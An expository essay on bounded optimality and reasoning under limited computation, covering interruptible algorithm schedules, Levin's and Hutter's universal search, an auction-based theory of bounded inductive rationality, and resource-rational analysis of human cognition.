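In one useful case, the constant is only 4. Some algorithms need to know in advance how much time they have, and may return nothing meaningful if stopped early. *Contract Scheduling With Predictions* (2020) calls these contract algorithms and says they are often easier to implement than interruptible ones, which can be stopped at any moment. *Contract Scheduling with Distributional and Multiple Advice* (2024) credits Russell and Shlomo Zilberstein with a 1991 method for turning a contract algorithm into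 an interruptible one. Their method runs the algorithm from scratch with a budget of 1 second, then 2, 4, 8 and so on, and keeps the result of the longest completed run.

The run with budget 2^i ends at 1 + 2 + … + 2^i = 2^(i+1) − 1 seconds, and the next one ends at 2^(i+2) − 1. If an interruption comes between these times, the elapsed time t is less than 4 × 2^i − 1, so the completed run of 2^i seconds is longer than t/4. The completed run is the smallest fraction of the elapsed time just before the next run ends.

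| Interrupted just before | Longest completed run | Share of elapsed time |
|---|---|---|
| 3 seconds | 1 second | 33.3% |
| 7 seconds | 2 seconds | 28.6% |
| 15 seconds | 4 seconds | 26.7% |
| 1,023 seconds | 256 seconds | 25.02% |

This finite-time guarantee holds at every moment after the first second. Before then there is no result to return, and *Decision-Theoretic Approaches for Improved Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (2025) notes that no schedule has such a bound if interruptions can come arbitrarily early.

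Doubling the budget for each new run is the best choice. If each budget is b times the one before, the worst ratio of elapsed time to longest completed run approaches b²/(b − 1), which is 4 for b = 2 but 4.5 for b = 1.5 and b = 3. According to *Interruptible Algorithms for Multiproblem Solving* (2018), no schedule has a worst-case ratio below 4.

Recent work also uses predictions of when the interruption will come. If someone expects it after 100 minutes, she can choose the first budget so that the last three runs take 12.5, 25 and 50 minutes and the 50-minute run ends just in time. If the prediction is correct, her longest completed run takes half the elapsed time. If the interruption comes two minutes early, her longest completed run is the 25-minute one, which is still more than a quarter of the elapsed time.

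A program given a quarter of the time can achieve much more or much less than a quarter of the result. A search that had time to check all strings of n bits can still check all strings of n − 2 bits, but a calculation that needs eight hours produces nothing in two.

Russell and Subramanian use the same schedule to build a universal program, which works without information about how deadlines are distributed. In the example with three rules, the best programs for deadlines of 1, 2, 4 and 8 seconds are to do nothing, run A, run A, and run C. A machine four times as fast can run these in turn and have A's recommendation after 0.5 seconds and C's after 2.75. On the original machine, no program can have any recommendation before 2 seconds or C's before 7. The universal program on the faster machine is therefore at least as good at every moment as any program on the original machine, provided it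 gets a signal when the deadline arrives.

### Universal search

Leonid Levin's universal search, published in 1973, also has a constant-factor guarantee, but its constant is far larger. It applies to problems whose answers are easy to check, such as finding the factors of a number. It runs all programs in parallel, gives each k-bit program a share 2^(−k) of the computing time, checks their outputs, and stops at the first correct answer. If finding an answer with some k-bit program and checking it takes t steps in total, universal search needs at most 2^k × t steps.

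The factor 2^k doesn't depend on the size of the problem. So if some program is the fastest up to a constant factor, and checking its answers takes no longer than finding them, universal search is too. Russell and Subramanian prove that this is equivalent to asymptotic bounded optimality for ordinary computing problems. But for a 100-bit program, the factor is about 1.3 × 10^30. If that program takes a microsecond, the guarantee allows universal search to take 4 × 10^16 years.

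Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, reduces the factor to 5. His algorithm starts from any exact specification of a function and divides its time among three tasks:

- It spends 10% on listing all proofs in a formal system, looking for ones that show that some program p computes the function within a time bound t(x) on each input x.
- It spends 10% on calculating these bounds for the present input.
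- It spends 80% on running the program with the lowest bound found so far, for 1 step, then 2, 4, 8 and so on.

For every program p that has such a proof, the total time on input x is at most

- 5 × t(x) + d × (the time it takes to calculate t(x)) + c.

Hutter's algorithm works without anyone knowing p beforehand. For example, if a provably correct method multiplies two n × n tables of numbers in about n² log n steps, the algorithm already matches it up to a constant factor on large enough tables, though nobody has discovered such a method. The restriction to programs with proofs is necessary because Manuel Blum showed that, for some problems, every program can be replaced by a faster one.

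The overhead is now in c and d, which depend on p but not on x. If the proof is L bits long, c is about 40 × 2^(L+1) × L², times a further constant that Hutter doesn't specify. With that constant set to 1, a proof of 1,000 bits, or about 125 characters, makes c about 10^309 steps. If p and the program for its time bound have 200 bits in total, d is about 6 × 10^61. The factor of 5 therefore matters only for inputs on which p takes roughly 10^308 steps.

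Hutter warns that notation that hides constants can be severely misleading, and gives his own theorem as an example. He also points out that the algorithm would do most of the computation counted in c only once if it kept its proofs for later inputs, and that researchers have used versions of Levin's search successfully on difficult learning problems. These are reasons to try such methods, but whether to trust them would depend on how they performed in the trials.

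### Promises and rewards

Since it is generally hard to find a bounded-optimal program, Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, ask instead what an agent should learn from the rewards it receives. In each round, the agent faces a finite set of options, estimates the reward it will get, chooses an option and receives a reward between 0 and 1. A hypothesis is a program that recommends an option and promises a reward in each round. The theory fixes a class of hypotheses, such as all programs within some time limit, and sets two conditions:

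- The agent must not overestimate its rewards on average in the limit. For every e > 0, the average of estimate minus reward over the first T rounds must be at most e from some T onwards.
- If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's estimate infinitely often, the agent must test it by following its recommendation in some rounds. In the rounds where the agent rejects the hypothesis, the running total of reward minus promise over these tests must tend to minus infinity.

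Either condition is easy to meet alone. An agent that always estimates 0 never overestimates, and one that always estimates 1 never has to test anything, because no hypothesis can give a higher estimate. An agent can use the two conditions together to decide what to do about quantities it can't compute.

Suppose that in round t the agent can take either a ticket that pays $1 if the 2^t-th binary digit of pi is a 1, or a sure payment of 40 cents in odd rounds and 60 cents in even rounds. Assume that no program with the agent's resources can predict these digits. One hypothesis always recommends the sure payment and promises exactly that amount. Its record stays at 0, so the agent can estimate less than the sure payment only finitely often. Another hypothesis always recommends the ticket and promises 49 cents. The ticket pays 50 cents on average, so this hypothesis's record rises with testing,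 and the agent can estimate less than 49 cents only finitely often. The same argument works for any promised amount below 50 cents.

In the limit, the agent's estimates must therefore be at least 50 cents in odd rounds and 60 cents in even rounds. Since it can't overestimate on average, it must also earn an average of at least 55 cents per round. It can do this only by taking the ticket in nearly all odd rounds and the sure payment in nearly all even ones. It behaves as if the digit had a probability of 50%, although neither condition is defined in terms of probability.

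The theory uses only the rewards that the agent receives, whereas regret also depends on what other options would have given. Oesterheld and colleagues describe a version of Newcomb's problem in which low regret is a bad goal because the rewards depend on a prediction of the agent's choice. An agent that always takes option 1 receives 0.75 but has regret, because option 2 would have given it 1. An agent that always takes option 2 has no regret, because option 1 would have given it the same reward, but it receives only 0.25.

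Oesterheld and colleagues show that an agent can meet both conditions by running an auction among the hypotheses. In each round, every hypothesis bids the reward it promises, or all its wealth if that is less. The agent follows the highest bidder and uses that bid as its estimate of the reward. The winner pays its bid and collects the reward. Every hypothesis also receives an allowance in each round, so even one that has lost everything can bid again later.

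The proof contains a finite-time guarantee. No hypothesis's wealth can fall below 0, so the agent's total overestimation after any number of rounds is at most the total allowance up to then. But the allowance also determines how soon a new hypothesis can win an auction. The table compares two possible allowances for hypothesis i in round n, assuming that another hypothesis bids 0.40 in every round.

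| Allowance | Limit on average overestimation after a million rounds | Hypothesis 10 can first win in about round | Hypothesis 10^30 can first win in about round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/(n × i²) | 0.00002 | 1.3 × 10^17 | e^(4 × 10^59) |
| 1/(√n × i²) | 0.0033 | 430 | 4 × 10^118 |

A larger allowance makes the agent's estimates less reliable but lets it test new hypotheses much sooner. Neither allowance helps with a 100-bit program, which might well be at position 10^30 on a list ordered by length.

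The theorems about the agent's earnings hold only in the limit. For example, if an easily identified option always pays at least L, the agent's average reward is at least L in the limit. The same holds for an option whose payoffs are unpredictable but average L. Oesterheld and colleagues stress that the agent need not bet 50–50 on digits of pi from the start, and that no theory can give the odds at which to bet on Goldbach's conjecture in practice.

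Like a logical inductor, the agent must use more computation than the programs it has to deal with, though here the extra factor can grow arbitrarily slowly. Otherwise, some hypothesis could compute the agent's choice each time, predict a reward of 1 for a different option, and never be tested.

### Choosing how to choose

In *Resource Rationality*, Icard (2023) formalizes the results-based view by defining a program's value as U − C, where U measures how well the program performs its task and C is a penalty for the computation it uses. The higher this value, the more resource rational the program is.

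An old objection is that this leads to a regress. If someone has to find the best way of thinking before she thinks, she has a new problem that may be harder than the original one, and she has to find the best way of thinking about that first. Icard replies that the formula assesses a program from outside, so the person running it doesn't have to calculate its value or try to maximise it.

Suppose a program's value is its score minus a penalty for the computation it uses. A quick method scores 0.70 with a penalty of 0.05, so its value is 0.65, while a careful method scores 0.90 with a penalty of 0.30, so its value is 0.60. A third program first works out which method is better, which adds a penalty of 0.10, and then uses the quick one, so its value is only 0.55. Deciding how to reason is penalized like any other computation, so the best program here uses the quick method without first comparing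 the two.

This answers the regress objection to the standard, but somebody still has to find the best program. Russell and Subramanian give this job to a designer, who does it once before the program runs. For some distributions of deadlines, she can find the best sequence of n rules in about n² steps, but in general the search is much harder. Icard cites an argument by Iris van Rooij and colleagues that finding the best strategy is often as hard as the task itself, and a related argument that we can't expect evolution to find it either.

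The difficulty matters most when the standard becomes a theory of how people think. Lieder (2020) uses bounded optimality to define human rationality as the best possible use of the mind's limited resources. In *Resource-rational analysis*, Lieder and Griffiths (2020) propose this as a general method for studying the mind, in which researchers work out the best strategy under certain limits and compare it with what people do. Rahnev (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis vs. resource-rational humans*, supports the method but objects that Lieder and Griffiths sometimes move from using it to claiming that people are resource-rational. The method and the claim need to stay separate, because a researcher can often make a model fit by adding another penalty, and such a fit is weak evidence that the mind optimises anything.

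Herbert Simon introduced the term "bounded rationality", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Bounded Rationality*. He thought that the mind's solutions to hard problems were somewhat arbitrary and not optimal. But a theory of the best use of limited resources can still be useful even if people fall short of it. Lieder, Callaway and Griffiths (2026), in *The Rational Use of Cognitive Resources*, use such a theory to improve human decisions as well as to explain them.

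### Which environments count

The best program also depends on the environments in which we judge it. In the example with three rules, C is the best choice for a deadline at 8 seconds and worthless for one at 6 seconds. A universal program removes the dependence on deadlines, but the best program still depends on the questions it has to answer.

Bounded optimality has a serious problem as a standard for logical uncertainty. If the only question is about one distant digit of pi, the best program just prints the right answer, as with Kosoy's optimal estimators, and nobody knows which program that is. For a single mathematical question, then, we could find the best program only by a lucky guess, so the standard is no more helpful than one that requires logical omniscience.

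A designer can fix this by including more questions than a program can store answers to. Suppose the program has to guess a million remote binary digits of pi and can be at most 1,000 bits long. If the digits behave like coin tosses relative to these programs, even the best of them will almost certainly get no more than 52% right, so its forecasts can't be much better than giving 50% for every digit. But the designer then has to decide which questions belong together.

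She could instead judge programs by her own probabilities, including both worlds in which the digit is a 1 and worlds in which it is a 0. But then she needs a probability for the digit before she can say which program is best, and a standard for logical uncertainty was supposed to provide that probability. The theory of Oesterheld and colleagues avoids both choices because it assumes no distribution over environments, but its guarantees about rewards hold only in the limit.

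### Good results and good inference

Even in the right environments, good results may not indicate good inference. Icard contrasts a traditional view, on which rationality concerns how a person's beliefs fit together and respond to reasons, with a "thin" conception, on which it is only acting in the way that leads to the best results. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* calls it controversial how far, if at all, limits on time and memory should affect theories of rationality. Icard grants that a chess player with a winning strategy in some sense ought to play it, even if nobody knows what it is.

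Results can also be too coarse to distinguish good probabilities from bad ones. If a program only has to accept or refuse bets at even odds, it makes the same choices whether it gives a claim a probability of 51% or 99%. We can instead make accuracy the goal, for instance by scoring each forecast by its squared error. The bounded-optimal program is then the best forecaster that the machine can run in the time allowed. But someone has to choose the scoring rule, and choosing squared error because it rewards honest probabilities is already a judgement about what good inference is.

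When computation carries a penalty, a program that scores well on accuracy can still be incoherent. Suppose it gives a claim a probability of 0.60 and its negation 0.50. Changing these to 0.55 and 0.45 lowers the total squared error by 0.005 whether the claim is true or false. If the penalty for checking and correcting the pair is more than 0.005, the better program leaves them unchanged. Someone who thinks coherence matters only because it improves results should accept this. Oesterheld and colleagues would like coherence as well, and leave open whether they can strengthen their two conditions so that the agent's estimates become coherent in the way a logical inductor's prices do.
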